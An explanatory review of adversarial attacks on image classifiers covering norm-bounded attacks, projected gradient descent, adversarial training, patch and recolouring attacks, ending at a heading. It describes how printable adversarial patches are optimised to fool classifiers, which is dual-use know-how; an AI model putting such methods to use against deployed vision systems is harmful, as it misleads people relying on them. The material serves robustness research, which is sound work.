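# Adversarial Patches and Recolouring: Attacks on Image Classifiers Outside the Norm Ball

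## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and norm limits

Adversarial patches and recolouring attacks alter a picture so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, puts it in the wrong one. A patch attack overwrites part of the picture with content the attacker chooses. A recolouring attack shifts the colours, often by a large amount, and leaves the shapes alone. Both are unusual in the study of adversarial examples, because most of that research allows the attacker only numerically small changes. Small changes are still the place to begin, since the vocabulary, the standard tests and most of the defences that researchers later tried against patches and recolouring came from research on them.

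### Images as numbers, classifiers as functions

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255, so every value lies between 0 and 1, and the smallest difference a file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004.

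Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is an array of 3,072 numbers, and the test set has 10,000 images. ImageNet has larger images and 1,000 much finer classes, such as container ship, garbage truck, golden retriever and tailed frog. Networks commonly take ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

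In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the classifier is a function that takes an array x and returns a list of scores F(x), one per class, which are never negative and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest score. The function has millions of adjustable parameters, written θ. The training program repeatedly adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the correct class y gets a low score.

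An adversarial example is an altered image that a classifier gets wrong even though the image's correct label has not changed. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes a human annotator in the definition as a second classifier, who gives the original and altered images the same label when the machine does not. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and the network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon.

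Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain why so faint a pattern matters. Suppose a score is the sum of all the numbers in the image, each multiplied by a weight. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. If the image has n numbers and the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image and a shift of 8/255 per number, about 3% of the range, the rise is roughly 96 times the average size of a weight. Each change is inconspicuous, but they all raise the score, so the effect grows with the size of the image. Neural networks are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

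### Measuring a change: three norms and epsilon

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. Nearly all of the literature uses the L-p norms. For a list of differences v, the L-p norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and three values of p matter in practice. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm, the limit as p grows, is simply the largest single difference. L0 counts how many entries changed at all (strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count). For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so that a pixel counts once whether one of its colours changed or all three.

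Take a greyscale image of three pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), and three ways of changing it:

| New image | Difference | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) | (0, 0.4, −0.3) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.8) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 3 | 0.17 | 0.1 |

The first two changes are the same size by L2 but differ by the other measures. The third, a slight brightening of the whole picture, is the largest by L0 and by far the smallest by L-infinity. The norm therefore determines which changes count as small.

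The limit on the norm is written ε (epsilon). All images within ε of the original form the norm ball around it, and a norm-bounded attack searches only inside that ball. The threat model consists of the ball and what the attacker knows about the classifier. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set up the field's main public leaderboard, fixed the values that most papers now use. Under L-infinity, these are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On the stored file's scale of 0 to 255, a CIFAR-10 value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and an ImageNet value of 100 anything from 96 to 104. Every number in the image may change by that much at once. For L2 on CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's limit is 0.5, which allows a shift of about 2.3 steps out of 255 in every number, or a drastic change to very few.

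Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a limit of this kind on the grounds that an 8-bit camera or file discards any difference finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to one. This reasoning supports only limits smaller than one step, and the standard limits are four and eight steps. For those, Croce and colleagues use a looser criterion, relying on thresholds that are established in the literature and meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the ball.

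### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard norm-bounded attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed images. PGD uses the same gradient-based method to adjust the image and raise the loss, while keeping the parameters fixed. Under an L-infinity limit, PGD follows these steps.

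1. Start from a random point in the ball, by adding to each number in the image a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run the image through the network, compute the loss for the correct label, and compute its gradient with respect to the image. The gradient shows, for each number, whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
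4. Project back into the ball: return any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and do the same for anything below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) )

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten rounds with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255 when training on CIFAR-10. If a pixel value is originally 100, the random start moves it to 103, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

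The loss has many local maxima inside the ball, and PGD may not find the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly equal loss values, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

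Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then updates the parameters on the attacked images with their original labels. Formally, it looks for parameters that minimise the average, over the training data, of the worst loss in each ball:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

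PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. A classifier trained this way is a norm-trained model. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on the output of their one-step attack in 2014. Mądry and colleagues found that this fails when ε is larger, because the network learns to handle only the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces and has no resistance to PGD. Training on a multi-step attack works better, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute.

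### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a label t chosen in advance, so it takes steps that lower the loss for t, while an untargeted attack takes steps that raise the loss for the correct label. Untargeted attacks are easier because any wrong label will do, and on ImageNet each image has 999 of them. The RobustBench leaderboard scores CIFAR-10 models against untargeted attacks.

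PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the network's parameters to compute the gradient. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys attacks that don't need the parameters. Query attacks send images to the classifier and use only its outputs. Some use the scores for all classes. Square Attack, for example, shifts the colour of randomly placed squares in the image and keeps each change that narrows the correct class's lead. Other query attacks use only the predicted label. One of these, SurFree (2020), needs 500 queries or fewer. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or borrows a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the resulting images on the real target. They often fool the target too, though success depends heavily on the substitute.

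Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments illustrate how much an attack's success depends on access to the network. Their network, trained on norm-limited adversarial examples, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Seven-step PGD with full access cut that to 50.0%. When the same attack was run on a separately trained copy and the resulting images were transferred, accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images. A defence that looks strong against transfer attacks may therefore have been tested only with attacks built on a poor substitute for the defended network.

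### Keeping score

Papers report results in two forms. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors under its stated limits. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. If images that were wrong beforehand stay wrong, either figure follows from the other:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

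In the 2017 experiments, a twenty-step attack reduced the norm-trained network's accuracy from 87.3% on unaltered images to 45.8%, a success rate of about 47%. The accuracy under attack and the success rate mean little without the threat model, and Mahmood and Rathbun warn against comparing success rates from papers that set different limits on the attacker.

Robust accuracy measured in this way is also an upper bound. An attack that finds no error in a ball has not shown that the ball contains none. Defensive distillation, an early defence, appeared to cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%; Carlini and Wagner then built better attacks and fooled the defended networks on every image they tried. (Certified accuracy, which rests on proof, bounds the true figure from below.)

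To make such failures rarer, Croce and colleagues score models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a third looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class, and the fourth is Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Each runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). For norm-trained models, it is modestly stronger than plain PGD. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255, and on these AutoAttack gives robust accuracies between 1.6 and 4.3 points lower than 100-step PGD. So Mądry and colleagues' conjecture was roughly right, at least for networks of this kind.

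Image classifiers have become more robust to norm-limited attacks since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) covers all 186 norm-trained models in the leaderboard's L-infinity and L2 tracks. The best L-infinity entry for CIFAR-10 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. For ImageNet the figures are 62.12% and 78.80%. The newest entry dates from 2024, so these numbers may understate what training can now achieve. The ImageNet models are also less accurate on unaltered images, scoring on average 8.5 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same design.

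### Why the norm ball became the standard

Convenience is a large part of why researchers use norm limits. A norm and a number specify the whole limit, so two laboratories can test the same thing. The norm ball is easy to search, because projecting back into an L-infinity ball means clipping each number separately, which takes very little computation. Mathematicians can also prove things about the ball, although computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general.

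The remaining reason for a norm limit is that, if the ball is small enough, everything in it looks like the original, so nobody has to ask human judges whether the label still holds. This isn't true of a large ball. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. At 8/255 the assumption mostly holds. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 relabel the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label, some because the attack had blurred the object past recognition and others because it had produced a convincing image of a different animal. That is about 7% of the full test set, but there were very few judges, and the network was unusually resistant, so an attacker had little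 to gain from noise alone.

Few researchers thought the norm ball fully captured similarity. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that no distance metric measures human perception perfectly, and Croce and colleagues call resistance to small L-p changes necessary but not sufficient.

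## What it means for an attack to leave the norm ball

Every change to an image has a size in every norm, whether or not the attacker keeps track of it. Researchers therefore speak loosely when they say, as they often do, that patches and recolouring differ from other attacks by dropping the norm limit. Mahmood and Rathbun, for example, class both as "non-traditional" attacks and write that one patch attack abandons norm constraints completely. Writing all the limits in the same form helps show which ball an attack leaves and why that matters.

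### Three limits in one notation

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and a rule T that assigns to each image x a set T(x) of images that the attacker may submit in place of x. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) takes this notation from earlier work by Jordan and colleagues. An untargeted attack searches T(x) for an image that the classifier gets wrong.

Some such rule is necessary. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the network's stored weights, or change the picture until it showed something else. They add that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

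For a norm-bounded attack, the set is the norm ball:

T(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The attacker can change each number in the image separately, as long as the changes taken together stay within a size limit. Here and below, every value must also stay between 0 and 1.

For a patch attack, *PatchCleanser* supplies the notation. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a defence against patches, describes the region with a mask r that has one entry per pixel, 0 inside the region and 1 outside it. If R is the collection of permitted masks, the set is

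T(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z : r ∈ R, z any image }

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original outside the region, and the second fills the hole with whatever z has there. There is no ε. R fixes the size, shape and position of the patch, and the values inside it are free. For one square of 39 by 39 pixels anywhere on a 224 by 224 image, R contains 186 × 186 = 34,596 masks. It could also contain all rectangles of a given area, or pairs of patches.

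For a recolouring attack, let xᵢ be the colour of pixel i, a triple of numbers, and let F be a family of permitted colour rules. Then

T(x) = { (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) : f ∈ F }

The same function f applies to every pixel, so pixels that have the same colour in the original also match in the result, wherever they are. Without limits, f could turn every colour the same grey and erase the picture. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore set a maximum distance that any colour may move and require similar colours to move in similar ways. Without the second restriction, f could shift two nearly identical greens in opposite directions and make a lawn look speckled.

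The three sets differ greatly in how much the attacker can choose. Inside a norm ball around a 224 by 224 colour image, the attacker chooses 150,528 numbers. For a 39 by 39 patch, the attacker chooses 4,563 numbers and a position. A colour rule may have very few numbers. *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses a rule with twelve for the whole image, which multiplies each pixel's colour by a 3 by 3 matrix and adds a constant colour. The paper describes the space of pixel-wise changes as "dense and narrow" and the space of colour changes as sparser but broader, so an attacker who recolours can change the image a lot, but only in a few directions.

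Chen and colleagues also show that there is a continuum between recolouring and ordinary noise. They cut the image into segments of similar colour and give each segment its own recolouring rule. With one segment, the whole image is recoloured by the same rule. With as many segments as pixels, each pixel can change separately, as in ordinary noise. An attack therefore resembles recolouring more closely when more pixels have to share a rule.

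An attacker who combines two kinds of change can reach images that neither reaches alone. Laidlaw and Feizi proved this for a greyscale image whose brightness the attacker may scale by up to a fraction ε₂, before changing each pixel by up to a smaller amount ε₁. With ε₂ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.05, brightening the two-pixel image (0.4, 0.8) by 20% gives (0.48, 0.96), and then raising the first pixel and lowering the second by 0.02 gives (0.50, 0.94). The pixels have now moved by 0.10 and 0.14, which puts the image outside the norm ball of radius 0.05. Scaling alone can't produce this image either, because the two pixels have changed by different proportions. The theorem requires only that some pixel be brighter than ε₁/ε₂, here 0.25, because scaling barely changes a dark pixel.

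### The same distance, very different pictures

If k numbers in an image each change by an amount a, the L2 distance between the original and the changed image is a × √k. Suppose the image has 224 by 224 pixels and all its values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so that a shift of 0.1 keeps them within the allowed range of 0 to 1.

| Change | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 by 39 patch, each value moved by 0.5 | 1,521 | 33.8 | 0.5 |
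| 0.1 added to every value | 50,176 | 38.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 added to or subtracted from each value at random | 50,176 | 38.8 | 0.1 |
| 4/255 added to or subtracted from every value | 50,176 | 6.1 | 0.016 |

The last row gives the largest L2 distance an attacker can reach inside the standard L-infinity ball for ImageNet. The patch and the brightening both move the image five or six times that far. By L-infinity, the patch is about 32 times the limit and the brightening about six times. The patch, which covers 3% of the picture, is the smaller change by L2 but the larger by L-infinity.

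Adding 0.1 everywhere (second row) gives a somewhat brighter photograph, while adding or subtracting 0.1 at random (third row) gives a grainy one. The two changes are identical in all three norms, and in every other L-p norm, because the formula uses only the absolute value of each difference.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, made this comparison with a real photograph, using a shift of 20 steps out of 255. They scored both results with SSIM, an index of structural similarity on which 1 means identical. The brightened copy scored 0.98 and the copy with random signs scored 0.40. A norm also doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of the original and the altered image in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged, but noise that was hard to see against a texture may become obvious. In another of Wang and Bovik's examples, a portrait of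 Einstein, a change of brightness, added noise, heavy compression and blur each gave a mean squared error (the square of the L2 distance, divided by the number of values) of 308 or 309, but the results looked very different.

The L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains both the brightened picture and the grainy one. The recolouring set contains the brightened picture but generally not the grainy one, in which pixels of the same colour have changed in different ways. Laidlaw and Feizi set a larger limit on colour changes because, if the attacker has to change all similar pixels together, edges and shading survive a shift that would ruin the image if each pixel changed independently.

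### Which ball, and at what radius

The phrase "leaves the norm ball" is hard to apply to patches, because they stay inside the ball under the L0 norm. Levine and Feizi (2020) observe in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* that a patch of m by m pixels is an L0 attack with a radius of m². The patch in the table therefore lies in the L0 ball of radius 1,521, whatever its colours.

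But patch attacks make up only a tiny part of the L0 ball. An L0 attacker may scatter the 1,521 changed pixels anywhere, and the number of ways to choose them is nearly 3,000 digits long. A patch attacker has 34,596 positions. Levine and Feizi applied an existing L0 defence, which classifies an image from small random samples of its pixels, directly to patches, and it did poorly. They attribute this to the defence making no use of the fact that the altered pixels are neighbours. On an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four pixels drawn at random include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps it only 25% of the time. A defender can exploit this difference only by assuming that the attack is a patch.

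Recolouring raises a similar difficulty, because any recolouring that changes no red, green or blue value by more than 0.1 lies in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1. Every image lies in some ball around every other. An L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains all possible images, and so does an L2 ball of radius 388 at this image size. Saying that an attack "leaves the norm ball" therefore means that it leaves the particular balls whose radii researchers use to train and test defences.

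A defender cannot stop patches simply by training on a wider ball. The smallest L-infinity ball that contains the patch in the table has a radius of 0.5, wide enough to include the uniform grey that Mądry and colleagues warned of, and no classifier can be right about every image in such a ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, using MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They attacked a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, altering only background pixels more than two pixels from a pen stroke. The digits remained legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. The changes were so large in every L-p norm that a ball wide enough to include them would also have included images of other digits.

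An attack outside the norm ball, such as a patch, can show how little a norm-trained model's robustness claim covers, but it does not refute that claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack paper must keep to the limits stated for a defence. If a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, misclassified images that exceed that limit do not break the defence, but they are worth publishing because they may show that the system is of limited use in practice.

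### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Researchers adopted norm limits partly as a proxy for similarity. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued that being within ε of the original is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, because an image can look like the original without being within ε of it, and can be within ε without looking like it.

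They argue that two images can look alike without being close in an L-p norm, and point to slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues. The classifier labelled a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck, though a viewer still sees the dog and the horse. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of 1. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point by shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel. People hardly notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change in any L-p norm. An attacker who searches only the norm ball will never find such images, and training a network only on images from the ball leaves them out.

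To argue against sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from a list of ten labels. Some saw originals, some saw adversarial images designed to fool only the network, and some saw images about as far from the originals but designed to mislead people as well. To make this last group of images for the L0 study, a member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two studies, an algorithm lowered the SSIM score while staying within the norm limit. The table gives the share of answers that matched the true label.

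| Study | Originals | Aimed at the network only | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, on average 4 to 5% of pixels, digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L0 case, changing a few well-placed pixels turned one digit into another, and the participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as others were in their right ones. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example from unedited MNIST images, a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 of their 784 pixels. Such a pair can be closer in both L0 and L2 than a digit and a noisy copy of itself, which is one reason Goodfellow preferred L-infinity.

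The two CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence against current practice. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times today's standard of 8/255, and an L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people, and Bartoldson and colleagues' relabelling suggests that the problem at 8/255 is real but modest. But shrinking the ball pushes even more harmless-looking images outside it. The brightened and grainy pictures show that no radius fixes both faults, because any ball large enough to include the brightened picture also includes the grainy one. For patches and recolouring, the failure of necessity matters more, since both attacks rely on images beyond the radius that people still label correctly.

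Defenders mostly accept all this but reply that the norm ball was never meant to model perception. Gilmer and colleagues, whose team included Goodfellow, report that the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy treated norm limits as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend work on it as a useful exercise, because its precision makes claims testable. They also think a classifier that fails on small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument in *Position*, looking back from research on language models, where nobody has found a comparable limit that would let researchers compare defences. They note that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved.

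The reply succeeds as a defence of the norm ball as a benchmark but is less convincing as a claim about other attacks. A classifier strictly needs to resist small norm-bounded changes only where a realistic attacker could make them, and a patch attacker cannot, because it has no access to pixels outside the patch. In principle, a classifier could withstand every patch and still be fooled by faint noise over the whole image. The hoped-for transfer has not appeared either. Gilmer and colleagues found in 2018 that the best solutions amounted to training on the metric itself and did not seem to help under other threat models.

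### Adversarial examples with no norm limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed dropping the norm ball. Its contest used a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. A defender's model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain, and had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary photographs correctly. Attackers received the full model and could submit any image, which didn't have to be close to an original. One confident error would defeat a defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win the main prize.

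With no original image to take a label from, people had to label each image. An attack counted only if every human judge agreed that the image was unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle, and the model gave the other answer. The image could look altered, so a photograph of a bird with a garish square in one corner would count if the model called it a bicycle.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found the term "unrestricted adversarial example" in loose use and gave it a stricter, formal definition. The original image x must have exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right, and the altered image x′ must be made from x by a transformation that is not defined by a pixel norm. These requirements exclude trivial successes, such as leaving a misclassified image alone or steering the classifier to a second label that is also correct. The altered image is then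 an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions.

1. The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. People rate x′ as looking about as unmodified as genuine images do. If R is the human rating of how modified an image looks, the average ratings differ by no more than a tolerance Δ: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

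Although Fazlija and colleagues call the third condition imperceptibility, it is a condition of realism, because the viewer sees only the altered image. A viewer who could compare it with the original might spot the change at once. Their experiments set Δ at 0.2. The standard also depends on the dataset the originals come from. ImageNet photographs are often old, badly lit and low in resolution, and an altered image with the same flaws can pass. Because the condition compares averages, it is easier to apply to a batch of an attack's images than to a single image.

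The definition excludes images that an attacker generates from scratch, which Brown and colleagues allowed. It includes attacks that stay within a norm limit on a network's internal representation of the image, as long as the pixels can change by any amount.

Patches and recolourings don't always preserve the correct label, as the first condition requires. A 39 by 39 patch could cover a distant bird completely, and an orange that turns yellow may pass for a lemon. If the label is preserved, an ordinary patch that fools the classifier meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because a square of unrelated pattern plainly does not belong in the photograph. Recolouring attacks aim to meet all three conditions, but the three attacks that Fazlija and colleagues showed to human raters fell short on realism.

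## Replacing a region with an adversarial patch

Most papers on patches write the patch formula with the mask reversed, so that m = 1 − r is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The attacked image is then

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where x is the original image and δ is the patch content. Take a row of four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), and the mask (0, 1, 1, 0). If δ has the values 1 and 0 in the two middle places, the result is (0.2, 1, 0, 0.8), whatever the middle pixels were before.

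An attacker adds norm-bounded noise to the existing image, so the final pixel values depend on both. A patch replaces the pixels it covers, so their new values are the same on a photograph of a dog as on one of a bridge. This is why an attacker can print a patch and stick it to an object.

The threat model limits the area, shape and number of patches. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 20 by 20 square covers 0.8% of the picture, a 40 by 40 square covers 3.2%, and a 50 by 50 square covers 5.0%. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any values, but the rules on position vary. Some attackers search for the best position in each image, some fix the patch in a corner, and some need a patch that works at any position.

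Success rates for patches are hard to compare without knowing the patch's size, whether it was made for one image and position, and whether the attack was targeted. A patch made for one image and one position can be much smaller than a universal patch, which has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Untargeted attacks also need less area than targeted ones.

An attacker with access to the network's gradients can find δ using a simplified form of PGD, which changes only the pixels inside the mask and clips them to the range from 0 to 1.

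### One printed patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a pattern that an attacker could print once and use anywhere, without knowing the scene, the lighting or the camera angle. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, such as "toaster". A(p, x, l, t) is the picture that results from scaling and rotating the patch by t and pasting it at position l on image x. E is the average over training images, positions and transformations. No program can compute this average exactly, so the training estimates it from random samples:

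1. Draw an image, a position, a scale and a rotation at random.
2. Transform the patch accordingly and paste it onto the image.
3. Run the image through the network and take the logarithm of the probability it gives the target label.
4. Follow the gradient back through the pasting and the rotation to the patch's own pixels, and shift them so that the logarithm rises.
5. Repeat with a new draw.

The logarithm gives most weight to the images on which the patch fails. Raising the target's probability from 1% to 2% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 100%, so further increases on images where the patch already works add little.

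The average covers many photographs, so the pattern cannot depend on its surroundings. It also covers many sizes and angles, so the pattern still works when a camera moves closer or tilts. The attacker needs the gradients only while making the patch. Brown and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could then share the finished patch online for others to print.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on five ImageNet networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19). They trained and tested one patch on a single network and another on all five, and they trained a third on four networks and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 test images. They published the success rates only as curves, which Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) summarised in *LaVAN* as showing that a patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about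 90% of cases, when the attacker has the network's gradients. A patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign had to cover about 35%. The patch trained on four networks was weaker. According to Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, such a patch does not reliably fool the fifth network if it covers less than 10% of the image.

As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was far less effective than the trained patches at making the networks classify the image as a toaster.

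For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed a toaster patch on a standard colour printer. VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch also on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch. Brown and colleagues also tried the patch on a phone app whose model they had not used in training, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They tested printed patches in a handful of scenes and did not report a success rate.

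Brown and colleagues attributed the effect to ImageNet's labelling. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item stands out most. They argued that the patch determines the network's prediction because it stands out more than any real object could.

### Two per cent of the picture, away from the object

A patch that covers a tenth of the picture and is placed at random may hide part of the object. Karmon and colleagues asked how small a patch could be if it stayed off the main object. They attacked Inception-v3, which takes 299 by 299 pixel images, with a 42 by 42 pixel square, about 2% of the picture. In the first experiments they placed it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the object.

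They also changed the objective. Instead of the target's probability, the program maximised the difference between two raw scores, which the network computes before it turns them into probabilities:

M(target | x′) − M(original | x′)

Each step therefore raises the target label's score and lowers the original label's score. In practice, the algorithm lowers the score of whichever label currently ranks highest.

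Karmon and colleagues made two versions of the patch. One kept its pixel values between 0 and 1, as in any picture. The other could use any values, which they likened to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. An ordinary image file cannot hold the second version, so its results are better evidence of what the network is sensitive to than of what an attacker can do.

The first experiments used unrestricted values and made a separate patch for each of about 100 combinations of image, target label and position. The network gave the target label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, and some wrong label in 98%. But shifting a patch by a single pixel restored the original label.

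Karmon and colleagues then drew a random image and position at every training step, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and produced patches for 14 target labels. They pasted each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

| Result on new images | Any values | Valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Target label, with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target label | 89% | 74.1% |
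| Any wrong label | 100% | 78.9% |

The patches with unrestricted values were no longer sensitive to position. When Karmon and colleagues moved them across whole images in steps of two pixels, the classifier no longer chose the original label in 97% of positions on average. Only the LaVAN patches made for a single image lack robustness to changes of location, though Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, describe LaVAN itself this way.

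Karmon and colleagues trained each LaVAN patch for one network and did not vary its size or angle, so it had to work under fewer conditions than the earlier patch. The two papers therefore do not establish that LaVAN is five times as efficient. Karmon and colleagues were not interested in a physical attack, and they describe the two projects as complementary.

Success also depended heavily on the original and target labels. With valid pixel values, the baseball patch succeeded on 98% of attempts against pictures of bullet trains, and the volcano patch on 5%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square can imitate a baseball's distinctive local pattern more easily than a volcano, which the network has to recognise by its overall form. Many patches looked like small versions of their target, with fur or eyes. Some original labels were hard to displace, and most patches never succeeded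 against pictures of academic gowns.

Karmon and colleagues doubted that patches work by standing out. They took patched images that the network misclassified and gradually adjusted all the pixels until the original label returned. If the network had been responding only to the patch, most of the adjustment should have fallen inside it. In some examples much of it fell on the object instead, and in others the patch region hardly changed.

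This is weak evidence against the account Brown and colleagues gave. The test finds the pixels where a small adjustment most easily restores the label, which need not be the pixels that caused the error. Strengthening the features of a whale may be easier than dismantling a patch, even if the patch alone caused the error. The test does suggest that the object still affects the label when a patch is present, and that the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two.

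### Textured patches found by queries

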